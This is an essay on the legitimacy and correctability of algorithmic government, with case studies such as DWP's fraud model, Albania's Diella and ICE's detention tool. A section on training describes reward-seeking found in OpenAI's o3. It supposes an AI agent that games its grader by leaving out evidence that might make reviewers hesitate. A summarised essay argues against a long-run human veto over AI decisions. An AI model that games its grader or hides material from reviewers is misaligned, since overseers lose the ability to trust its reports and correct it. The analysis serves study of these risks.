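# Legitimacy and correctability of algorithmic governance: who sets the goals and who can override the system

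## How a public decision is automated and where people exercise power over it

An automated public decision is a decision by or for a public body in which software produces or largely determines the outcome. Tax offices use such software to assess returns, and benefits agencies use it to screen claims. Public bodies have also used it in decisions about detention, school grades, organ transplants and government contracts. Germany first automated routine mass procedures in the 1960s, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026, *Germany*). Early systems applied rules that programmers wrote by hand. Many newer ones contain a trained model, which is a statistical formula fitted to past cases. A few now use AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, such as reading letters and assembling a file.

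Automating public decisions is appealing partly because software takes no bribes and has no relatives to favor when awarding contracts. Economists describe the problem with human officials in terms of principals, who want a task done, and agents, who do it on their behalf (an older sense of "agent" than the one in "AI agent"). Voters are principals to a parliament, the parliament to a department, and the department to its staff. Problems arise when an agent knows more than the principal and also wants something different. People still choose a program's purpose, build it, run it and hear complaints about it, even though replacing a clerk with a program seems to remove one self-interested agent from the chain. The easiest way to find these people is to follow a single decision from start to finish.

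### From statute to appeal

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover costs before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, and uses a trained model to look for fraud among the requests, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's entry in the government's register of algorithms.

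Authority begins with Parliament, which sets out in legislation who qualifies for each benefit and how officials must calculate the amount. DWP must then pay on time and in full. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) reports estimates for 2025-26 of £9.9 billion in overpayments, £1.2 billion in underpayments through official error, and a further £3.7 billion that claimants were eligible for but missed through their own mistakes. DWP's new target is to reduce the overpayment rate to 2.8% by 2028-29, and an agency that aimed to reduce the £3.7 billion instead would build different software.

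A system's goal-setter decides what it should achieve and how to weigh competing aims. For advances, several parties share this role: the legislators, the ministers whose manifesto promised to cut waste, and the department that turned the promise into a percentage. Their focus on cutting waste is common. Eurofound's *Digitalisation of social protection* (2025) reports that European agencies often use digital tools to identify overpayments but rarely to find people who miss out on benefits.

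Next, someone has to choose a proxy for fraud, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the policy aims at. DWP's model learns from past requests which characteristics of a claim went with a bad outcome, then gives each new request a probability of being fraudulent. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when an official went on to refuse payment. Refusal therefore stands in for fraud, and the model's measured performance improves when an official turns away an honest claimant whom the model had referred. The error can also persist, because the results of human reviews flow back into the algorithm for further learning, as shown in The Guardian's diagram *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023).

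The builder chooses which past cases a model learns from, which facts about a claim it uses, and what counts as success. In a system of hand-written rules, the builder's power lies in translating the statute into code, and a lawyer can in principle compare the two. A trained model contains no written rules to compare with the statute. DWP involved no outside company in its advances model, so it is both the builder and the operator (the public body that runs a system and acts on its outputs). Elsewhere, a contractor may build the system.

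To turn a probability into an action, the operator needs a threshold score above which the system acts. Where to set it depends on which mistakes the operator would rather make. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the model flags requests that score above the threshold, and DWP staff then review them. The register entry does not give the threshold, and DWP has withheld the model's architecture, its datasets and the scale of its use under a freedom-of-information exemption.

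Requests that no fraud control flags are approved automatically, typically on the same day. A flagged request goes to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. Honest claimants who pass this check wait a median of one day longer. The reviewer sees no risk score and does not know that the model sent the case, and DWP mixes in some low-risk requests so that a referral reveals less about the risk. These precautions address automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when their own information should lead them to reject it. Evidence is needed to judge how well reviewers catch errors, since their presence alone does not show this. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament in a letter cited in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that over three years DWP staff refused about 7,000 of the requests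 the model had flagged, directly saving under £5 million.

DWP tells claimants in its privacy policy, in general terms, that it may process their data with AI. Claimants whose requests fail can use the ordinary appeal process, and DWP has no separate one for cases that began with the model. Blinding officials to a case's origin protects the review, but it also means they cannot tell claimants whether the case came from the model. Claimants would need to know that to challenge the model as well as the refusal.

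Courts and tribunals are the last place a person can challenge a decision, and their main power is to demand reasons. A Chinese example in the same comparative survey, *Case 5 Erroneus Determination by a Fiscal Program* (2026), concerns a tax program that gets a bill wrong. The court would probably quash the payment notice if the authority could give no reason beyond the algorithm's output.

Auditors and regulators examine the whole run of decisions rather than a single one. They help make an operator accountable, meaning that it must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The National Audit Office, which is independent of the government, has qualified DWP's accounts for 38 years running because of fraud and error in benefits. It also disputes some of the department's labels. DWP blames claimants for certain overpayments caused by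 undeclared income, even though it already had that income in its own records. The model itself gets less outside scrutiny. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into whether the model disadvantaged them and was satisfied, but DWP had shown it classified material that the public has not seen. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud 'underdeveloped', say MPs* (2026) reports that the register held only 125 entries for the whole of government in March 2026, and officials admitted that some systems were missing from it.

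### How much the software decides

The advances model uses automation with human review. Software sorts the cases, and a person has to act before anyone loses out. DWP makes the stronger claim that a human makes every payment decision, but this is hard to reconcile with the same register entry, which compares flagged requests with requests "approved automatically". It would be fairer to say that people make the refusals and software approves many of the other requests.

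Under full automation, no official takes part in the decision. Since 2017, German tax authorities have been able to issue, correct and revoke tax assessments exclusively by automated means, unless something in the case calls for an official. A risk-management system picks out doubtful returns, which an official must check by hand, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter on the scheme. Outside tax and social welfare, German law is stricter, and an authority may fully automate an administrative act only where a specific legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that German agencies have barely used this option so far. In a more delicate area than tax, the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg fully automated its decisions on applications for social benefits, as AlgorithmWatch has documented.

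Decision support leaves the most to the official. The software gathers information, summarises it or recommends a decision, and a person decides. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is piloting such a tool, which Bracken (2026) describes in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. The IRS already uses trained models to spot anomalies in returns. The new tool is an AI agent that would handle returns already under suspicion. It would read what the taxpayer sends in, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee once it was ready for a decision. Jim Clifford, the IRS director who described the pilot, said humans would still make the judgments.

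The boundaries between these degrees are less clear in practice. The European Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if it significantly determines the bank's refusal of credit, even though the bank makes the final decision. On that reasoning, human review is in effect full automation when the official nearly always follows the score. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer relay the sensible objection that it is much harder to prove how much someone relied on a score than whether a human took part.

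AI agents make this harder still. A scoring model applies one fixed formula to every claim, which an auditor can test on thousands of old cases. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as planning, adapting to context and pursuing goals across sequences of actions. In the IRS pilot, the employee would still decide, but from a file the agent had put together, and the summary might leave out the page with the taxpayer's best argument. Some of the power over the outcome would therefore be exercised before the file reaches the employee who formally holds that power.

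Staffing limits also push agencies to take humans out of the loop. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to the department's resources. Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

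### An invented benefits agency

Operators seldom publish enough to work out who gets flagged and who gets missed, so an invented example is useful. Suppose a benefits agency screens 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are overpaid and 98,000 are correct. The agency has one model and is choosing between a low threshold (setting A) and a higher one (setting B). A flag opens an investigation of the claimant. A flag is wrongful if the rules do not call for adverse action against the person flagged, which here means anyone with a correct claim.

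| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Correct claims flagged (wrongful flags) | 4,900 | 980 |
| Total flags | 6,500 | 1,980 |
| Wrongful share of flags | 75% | 49% |
| Overpaid claims missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Claims sorted correctly | 94,700 | 98,020 |

The wrongful share is the number of correct claims flagged divided by all flags. It is about 75% under A (4,900 / 6,500) and about 49% under B (980 / 1,980). These shares are high even though A flags only 5% of correct claims and B only 1%, because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1. Moving from B to A catches 600 more overpaid claims but puts 3,920 more people under investigation without cause, about 6.5 for each extra overpayment found.

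The results of one real system fall between A and B. Two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that a DWP system flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate, affecting more than 200,000 people, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). DWP had expected much better. In the pilot, two out of three flagged cases had involved a wrong payment, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures.

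The example also helps with reading official performance figures. DWP rates its advances model 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random sample. In the invented agency, 2% of all claims are overpaid, against roughly 25% of the claims that setting A flags, so A does about twelve times better than chance, yet three in four of its flags are wrongful. To work out the wrongful share from such a multiple, readers also need to know how common fraud is, and Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no random checks that would measure the exact proportion of fraudulent advance requests.

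### Two questions that accuracy leaves open

Accuracy, the share of claims sorted correctly, is 94.7% for setting A and 98.02% for setting B. A system that flagged nobody would score 98%, so by this measure A is worse than not screening and B is barely better. Few agencies would accept that conclusion, because accuracy counts a missed overpayment and a needless investigation as equal errors, and few people think they do equal harm. Someone has to decide how the two harms compare, which is a decision about goals. Greater accuracy would not remove the need to decide on goals, since even a flawless detector of overpayments would do nothing for people whom the agency pays too little.

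The first question is who sets the goals and what gives them the right to do so. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is separate from how good those decisions are. Engin and colleagues also treat the ability to govern and the legitimacy of governing as separate requirements, since a state can have either without the other.

The second is who can override the system. Override can mean three different powers. Case override is the power to reverse or replace the output for one person, which a reviewer or a tribunal may hold. System override is the power to suspend or withdraw the whole system. For example, Sweden's social insurance agency dropped a model that flagged people for benefit fraud investigations after the data protection authority intervened, as Computer Weekly reported in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Goal revision is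 the power to change what a system is for or how it weighs its aims. Together these powers do much to determine a system's correctability, the degree to which people can notice its errors, contest them, stop them and undo them. An accuracy rate does not measure any of this. Setting B would sort 98% of claims correctly whether every wrongly flagged claimant could get a decision reopened within a week or none of them could.

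## The case for a ruler with no interests of its own, and whether a machine is one

Goals and overrides would need less attention if people could trust the ruler completely. The hope that a machine could be that ruler depends on four premises:

1. Bad government comes mainly from rulers' private interests, meaning their own stake in the outcome, such as money, office or favours to friends.
2. An automated system has no private interests.
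3. It is at least as competent as the people it would replace.
4. Better decisions are enough to justify giving it power.

The next section, "What goes wrong even when rulers are selfless", tests premise 1, and "What gives a decision-maker the right to decide" tests premise 4. Whether premise 3 holds depends on the task and changes as AI improves, so it is simplest to grant it for the sake of argument.

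The argument works only if the system's decisions are free of private interests. Premise 2 looks like the safest of the four because software has no use for a bribe, but private interests can still get in through the people who run the system or through its settings. In newer systems, training may also produce something that works like an interest even though nobody put it there.

### From Plato's guardians to public choice

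In the *Republic*, Plato tries to design a ruling class with no private interests. The rulers, called guardians, own nothing beyond bare necessities. They eat together, live in houses that anyone may enter, and never handle gold or silver. The other citizens give them only enough to live on for the year. Later in the dialogue, Plato has the guardians hold partners and children in common, so that no parent knows which child is theirs. He argues that guardians who owned land and money would become landlords and farmers, and enemies of the citizens they were supposed to protect.

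In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only private interest. He thought this was the safer assumption, though he did not believe people really are like this, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained this partly by saying that people behave worse in groups. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat for personal gain will do it for a party. This counts somewhat against premise 1, since loyalty to a party is not quite a private interest.

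James Madison applied the same caution in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", Madison wrote, and if angels governed, their government would need no controls. Since people must govern people, Madison wanted to give each branch the means and the motive to resist the others. Officials' ambition is then useful because it makes them guard their own powers.

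In the twentieth century, economists turned Hume's maxim into a research programme, public choice theory, which makes the same assumptions about the motives of politicians and officials that economists make about buyers and sellers. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, used it to compare voting rules. Niskanen (1971), in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, modelled the heads of public agencies as people who want bigger budgets. Such an agency head takes no bribes and may break no law, so the private interests in premise 1 include much more than corruption.

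Hume and Madison designed government around self-interest because they saw no way to get rid of it. Advocates of automated government return to Plato's project of creating rulers without private interests, but with machines instead of people. They can even cite Madison, who conceded that a government of angels, without the usual human failings, would need no checks. Their case then depends on whether a machine is that kind of ruler.

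### Two modern versions

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin, and asks whether the society should use it. People give the box information, constraints and goals, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies serve the goals much better than human experts' policies do, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how the box arrives at its answers, even afterwards.

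Sætra's case for letting AI make and carry out policy rests on three premises. The first is that a society should use politics to establish its fundamental moral values, and that people should judge policies by them. The second is that the society should then carry out the policies that best meet those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, such as engineering and complex economic questions. Sætra does not think current AI could fill this role, and says the paper's argument is void until some AI can.

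Humans would keep control of the fundamental goals, which makes the proposal more modest than the phrase "rule by AI" suggests. In one of Sætra's examples, people would decide how much they care about traffic flow compared with casualties, and the system would adjust speed limits to conditions on the road. Sætra also cites the "AI Economist", a research system whose tax policies both raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. Ordinary citizens might even find it easier to join debates over values if they no longer had to master the details of tax law.

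An old objection to rule by experts is that experts, like other people, tend to pursue their own interests even when their job is to serve the public. When Sætra compares machines with human experts, this objection seems not to apply to machines. Sætra adds that if power corrupts, a ruler without a corruptible nature has an advantage over today's politicians.

As Sætra recognises, the argument depends on the box being magical. Nobody made it, so nobody could have built their own aims into it, and no group would have particular grounds to object to its rule. Real systems have makers, so giving AI power also gives some power to the companies and individuals who create it, most of whom want to make a profit. Sætra therefore requires supervision of any AI that humans have made, along with backup arrangements in case it fails and a human council to hold it to the goals. The thought experiment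 stipulates premise 2 for the box, but Sætra doesn't claim that it holds for anything people build.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay that came out of a stay at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that humans should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, including the moral ones that Sætra reserves for people. The AIs would have to think carefully about moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. Adelstein thinks locking in today's moral beliefs would be a terrible mistake, as it would have been for any past society.

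The case has three parts. The first is virtue. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim for it directly, so there is less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could be. The second is intellectual ability, where the essay predicts that AI will far exceed humans. The third is speed, since rapid technological change may force decisions faster than people can make them. The essay compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already delegate decisions.

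In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog hardly mentions bribery or favouritism, and thinks the larger problem is that people rarely ask what would be right and often don't act on the answer when they have it. Nearly every past society practised some form of oppression that it took for granted. Most people today have never thought about the suffering of wild animals, and if a superintelligent AI told them it mattered, most would probably not care much. This is why Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to decide rather than just advise, and opposes a human veto in the long run, but would keep an early handover reversible. This diagnosis differs from premise 1, because a ruler who is not corrupt can still fail in this way.

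The essay sets six conditions before any handover of most critical decisions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly working toward other ends. It could come from good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from research into their internal workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they look for moral truths and change their views for good reasons. Professional philosophers could help judge this.
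- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to revise their values.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and shift only in response to reasons, which is not true of current models.
- **Intelligence:** they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more capable than humans before they take over most of them.
- **Testing:** they have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have then spent a period making high-stakes decisions together with humans.

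The first condition is close to premise 2, but it is reasonably presented as something people must establish beforehand. The essay does say that AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would probably make better decisions than most presidents if it were coherent enough for the job. The evidence is mostly models' answers to high-stakes questions. Good answers are some evidence about character, but an AI with hidden aims would also have reason to give them, so they can't settle whether the condition is met.

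Bentham's Bulldog also takes seriously the danger that a company or government would build an AI to serve itself, and suggests two remedies. One is an international project, or regulation, to prevent AIs that are loyal to a single party from gaining too much power. The other is to hand decisions to AI only where leading models from rival companies agree on the plan, while investigators check for collusion. Requiring agreement would filter out aims on which the companies differ, but it would do less about aims they share. For example, if every developer preferred light regulation of AI companies, their models might agree on that without any collusion.

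### Diella and the agency behind it

Albania has applied the argument about private interests in a government programme, at least on paper. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a virtual minister called Diella. According to Reuters (2025), it would manage and award all government contracts with private companies and help make Albania a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption". Public tenders had long been a source of scandal there, and Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030. In January 2026 Rama called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is not easy to be totally fair, as quoted in Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article.

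A week after the announcement, the government played a three-minute speech by the avatar on two large screens in parliament. The script stated premise 2 almost word for word, describing Diella as having no citizenship, but "no personal ambition or interests either". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reported for the Associated Press that they believed the project was a way to hide graft but did not explain how.

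Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find documents on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the presidential decree that appointed the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree instead gave Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Formally, then, a minister meant to have no interests of its own was under the control of the politician who led the government whose contracts it was meant to keep clean. A month after the launch, the government had published nothing about the system's training data, its code or who supervised it.

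There is still no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, who saw no sign that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The article also reports that Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, is suing for €1 million. Bisha says her contract covered a chatbot for one year, not a minister. The government says the claim has no basis.

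The more serious trouble came in December 2025 at the agency that developed Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which also runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) accused its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Both were placed under house arrest. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), prosecutors allege that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, led the group, and that it used intimidation and violence to make competing companies drop their complaints. They also accuse three other businessmen of helping through fictitious invoices and sham bids.

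As the investigation grew, French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026 and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August. By then SPAK had looked into 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The article adds that the investigation has not established a former deputy prime minister's separate claims that Agasi coordinated criminal groups for Rama. Prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused by mid-August, and the contracts for Diella's own development were not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that Karçanaj was still under investigation in early November, but that the Supreme Court had replaced her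 house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month.

Articles in several languages falsely reported in December 2025 that police had arrested Diella itself for taking a bribe in cryptocurrency. The Tirana Times explained that the story began as satire and that Pravda, a Russian disinformation network, spread it as news.

A defender of premise 2 can fairly say that the machine has yet to be tried, since the charges are unproven and Diella never decided anything that a bribe could have influenced. But if the allegations are true, an incorruptible program scoring the bids would have stopped an official from marking up a favourite's score, yet could have done little about threats to rival bidders outside the system or a tender value that officials had inflated before any bids arrived. If a frightened company withdrew, the program would have compared the remaining bids impartially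 and might still have picked the winner that the group wanted. The agency's leaders could also have tried to corrupt the scoring, since their agency controlled the software. The press raised the same worry in January 2026. Alfapress' *New York Times*, another summary of the American newspaper's article, asks whether developers could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. It also quotes an expert who pointed out that the government had not interfered with the investigation.

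By November 2026 the government's account of Diella's role had become unclear. In Paris on 10 November, Rama said the aim was to conduct public procurement entirely with AI, according to *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*, a report by Aleksi (2026) for Albania's public broadcaster. Later that month Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system. The government's official summary, which heads the transcript of his speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, promised that technology would support every step while "decision-making will remain human". On the government's own timetable, AI has yet to enter the process, since an undated notice from the same agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the target as autumn of the following year.

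Leaving decisions to humans is a considerable retreat from the promise of September 2025, but Diella would still do a lot under the plan in the speech. It would pull a company's records from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect paperwork. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the methods for evaluating bids. Control over any of these makes it easier to rig a tender. A specification that only one company can meet settles the result before anyone compares prices, and prosecutors' allegations about AKSHI include inflated tender values. Whoever controls Diella's settings could therefore shape the choice even if a human signed every contract.

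Rama's own figures also suggest that governments can reduce corruption risks in more ordinary ways. According to the agency's transcript, 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 involved direct negotiation without a competition, compared with 2.4% in the past year. Only 23% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. Albania reached these numbers before any AI took part in awarding contracts. The government is reporting on itself, and a tender with sham rival bidders would count as competitive. Still, changes in law and procedure seem a plausible reason for the improvement, and prosecutors with some independence from the government brought the AKSHI case. Relying on such rules and prosecutors is closer to Madison's approach than to Plato's.

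### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

In the next case, nobody needed to break into a system or bribe anyone. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport and, for many of them, must decide whether to detain them while their cases proceed. Since 2013 its officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment. An officer enters facts about the person, such as criminal history and family ties. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then makes a recommendation. An officer or supervisor makes the decision and does not have to follow the recommendation.

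At first the software could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. In 2017, after President Trump ordered an end to "catch and release", ICE removed the option to recommend release. Rosenberg and Levinson (2018) reported the change for Reuters in *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home*. The software still rated people as low risk but could no longer recommend releasing them.

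The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a group of public defence lawyers, sued ICE in 2020 over detention in the New York area. According to ICE's own records, which the plaintiffs relied on, its New York office released about 47% of the people whom the software rated as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% between June 2017 and September 2019. The plaintiffs argued that the office had in effect adopted a policy of releasing nobody, although the law required an individual decision in each case. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge found that they were likely to succeed and issued a preliminary injunction ordering the office to stop the practice and assess people individually.

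Changing the software's recommendations may not explain the whole drop. ICE's leaders were giving officers stricter instructions during the same period, and officers could still release people against the recommendation. The figures don't show how much of the drop was due to each of these causes.

Whether a private interest was at work is also debatable. The president had campaigned on stricter enforcement, so a supporter could describe the change as a public official keeping a promise to voters. A critic could point out that keeping such promises helps politicians win office, and that winning office is a private interest by the definition in premise 1. The software worked the same way under either description. This is the difficulty for premise 2, because a system with no aims of its own carries out whatever aim its operator gives it.

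To change how thousands of officers treat low-risk detainees, an agency normally has to instruct and persuade them, and some will object or quietly carry on as before. In this case, one edit to the software changed the starting point for every officer who used it. Plato's guardians would presumably have judged such an order for themselves. But the software also recorded a risk rating for each person, so the plaintiffs could compare releases of low-risk people before and after the change. The same shift in policy would have been much harder to prove if officers had relied on unrecorded hunches.

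### Tendencies that come from training

The interests discussed so far belong to people. Training can also give a system a tendency that none of its makers chose, so a machine might acquire something like an interest of its own.

Many recent AI models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of tasks, and a grader, which may be a program or another AI model, scores each attempt. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants. A model could score well by trying to meet the user's needs, or by doing whatever it has learned that the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users need, both tendencies produce the same behaviour, so nobody can tell from the behaviour which one the model has.

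*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users and developers. Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then looked at which its behaviour matched. To give an invented example, if a model learned that the grader favours short answers while users prefer thorough ones, the length of its answers would show which it was following.

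Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. They all came from the same run, so the natural explanation is that more reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency to seek reward. Comparing two unrelated models would have left many other explanations open.

The result is limited evidence about government. It covers one run with no safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. It shows a trend over training, so an agency cannot use it to estimate how often a particular system would put its grader first. It also does not apply to simpler systems such as DWP's advances model, which cannot represent what a grader would reward.

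The experiment also does not show that o3 has interests in the sense of premise 1. The model gains no money or office from a high score and has no friends to favour. Whether it wants anything is an open philosophical question that behaviour like this does not answer. Someone who defends premise 2 only on the ground that machines have no stake in the outcome can accept every result in the paper.

But the narrow defence doesn't help the wider argument much. A principal-agent problem can arise whenever something pulls an agent toward a different result from the one its principal wants, whether or not the agent feels any desire, and an AI agent could have such a pull. For example, a tax office might train one to prepare case files, with a grader that gives high scores to files reviewers approve without questions. Good files would earn approval, but so would files that leave out whatever might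 make a reviewer hesitate. An agent that had learned to seek the score could drift toward leaving such things out, and its reviewers might take their own lack of questions as a sign of good work.

People who investigate human officials know roughly where to look, because knaves of Hume's sort tend to want money, and money leaves traces. The Albanian authorities, for example, have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Reward-seeking leaves no such traces. To look for it in a government's AI agent as Højmark and colleagues did, an auditor would need versions of the model from different stages of training and permission to train them further. In most cases only the developer could provide either.

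## What goes wrong even when rulers are selfless

According to premise 1, bad government comes mainly from rulers' private interests. If so, a government of selfless officials, human or machine, would have few problems. Economists have tested part of this premise by comparing how much money governments lose to corruption with how much they lose to waste that benefits no official.

### Corrupt waste and ordinary waste

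Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, called these two kinds of loss active and passive waste. Waste is active if the official who makes the decision gains from it, as with a bribe. It is passive if the official gains nothing, as when they don't know the going price or red tape drives up costs. The distinction depends on whether the official benefits, so passive waste can still be somebody's fault (the section "How errors are found, stopped and repaired" covers whether anyone was at fault for Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for claiming back welfare payments).

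An earlier study examined what Italian public bodies paid for ordinary goods such as paper, desks and phone contracts. Lotti and Spagnolo (2022), who later reanalysed the data in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, count 6,068 purchases by 208 bodies between 1999 and 2005. Some bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent goods. The price alone doesn't show why, since a bribed official and a badly informed one can both overpay for the same printer.

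In 2000, Italy set up a purchasing agency, Consip, which made it possible to distinguish active waste, such as corruption, from passive waste, such as overpaying out of ignorance. Consip negotiated national agreements that let any public body order goods at a fixed price. An official who orders this way chooses neither the supplier nor the price, and so has little to offer in return for a bribe. Corrupt officials therefore have a reason to avoid Consip, while officials who overpay out of ignorance have a reason to use it. If the bodies with the highest costs were the most eager to buy through Consip, their overpayment was probably passive. Bandiera and colleagues found this pattern in the data and attributed 83% of the estimated waste to passive causes and 17% to active ones.

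FREE Policy Briefs, an economics series, reports their estimate that Italian public bodies would have saved 21% of their spending if they had all paid as little as the cheapest tenth of buyers. If the same split applies to that 21%, then of every €100 spent, about €17 was passive waste and less than €4 was lost to corruption.

The split warrants some caution. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) reported that the central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies. Central bodies also used Consip more, but Lotti and Spagnolo point out that the law had obliged them to use it for longer, so they may have done so partly because they had to. However, officials could easily escape the obligation by saying that Consip's products did not meet their needs, and ministries still made 47% of their purchases elsewhere after Consip had entered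 a market.

The study also covers only standard goods. Their prices are easy to compare, which probably discourages bribery, so I expect the corrupt share to be higher for motorways or weapons.

Passive waste is not always selfless either. An official who overpays because comparing quotes is tedious takes no bribe but avoids some work. So the 83% is the share of waste that corruption does not explain, and devoted officials would avoid some of it.

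Corruption also looks secondary in a later study, *Declining Free Lunch* (Fritz, Incoronato and van der List, 2025), which examines EU regional development grants that Italian towns can spend without cutting anything else. Towns left 20% of the committed money unspent, mostly because projects stalled (13.5%) or never began (5.2%). Towns with more municipal staff per inhabitant left less unspent, while the number of corruption cases among a town's officials was unrelated to the total amount unspent. Corruption did correlate with more money committed to unfinished projects, perhaps because officials can take a cut of the first contracts. These are all correlations, and the one with staffing is modest. Staffing one standard deviation higher went with about one percentage point less unspent money.

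Corruption still costs the public a good deal where it occurs. In *Politicians on Corporate Boards and the Cost of Public Procurement*, Baránek and Titl (2024) found that Czech contractors with board ties to political parties won overpriced contracts without delivering better quality.

### Experiments with officials' discretion

Governments often respond to corruption by giving officials less freedom, which can be expensive if the officials were using that freedom well. In Punjab, Pakistan, procurement officers buy goods for public offices, but the independent Accountant General's office must approve payments to suppliers. In 2014 Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the provincial government to assign 600 officers at random to four groups. The first group received more autonomy, which shifted payment decisions from the Accountant General's office to the officers.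 The second competed for prizes for getting good value, worth between half a month's and two months' salary. The third got both changes and the fourth got neither.

The World Bank's *What we've been reading about rules and discretion in public procurement* reports that autonomy cut prices by 9% without reducing quality, while the prizes had no effect on value for money. Autonomy outperformed prizes most where the Accountant General's office approved a large share of purchases in June, the last month of the financial year. The researchers took late approvals as a sign that the office and the officers had conflicting aims. Suppliers who expect to wait for payment also have a reason to charge more.

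The officers may not have been selfless, but on average the check on them cost more than any abuse it prevented. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, recommends giving officials more freedom to buy and then rigorously auditing their purchases.

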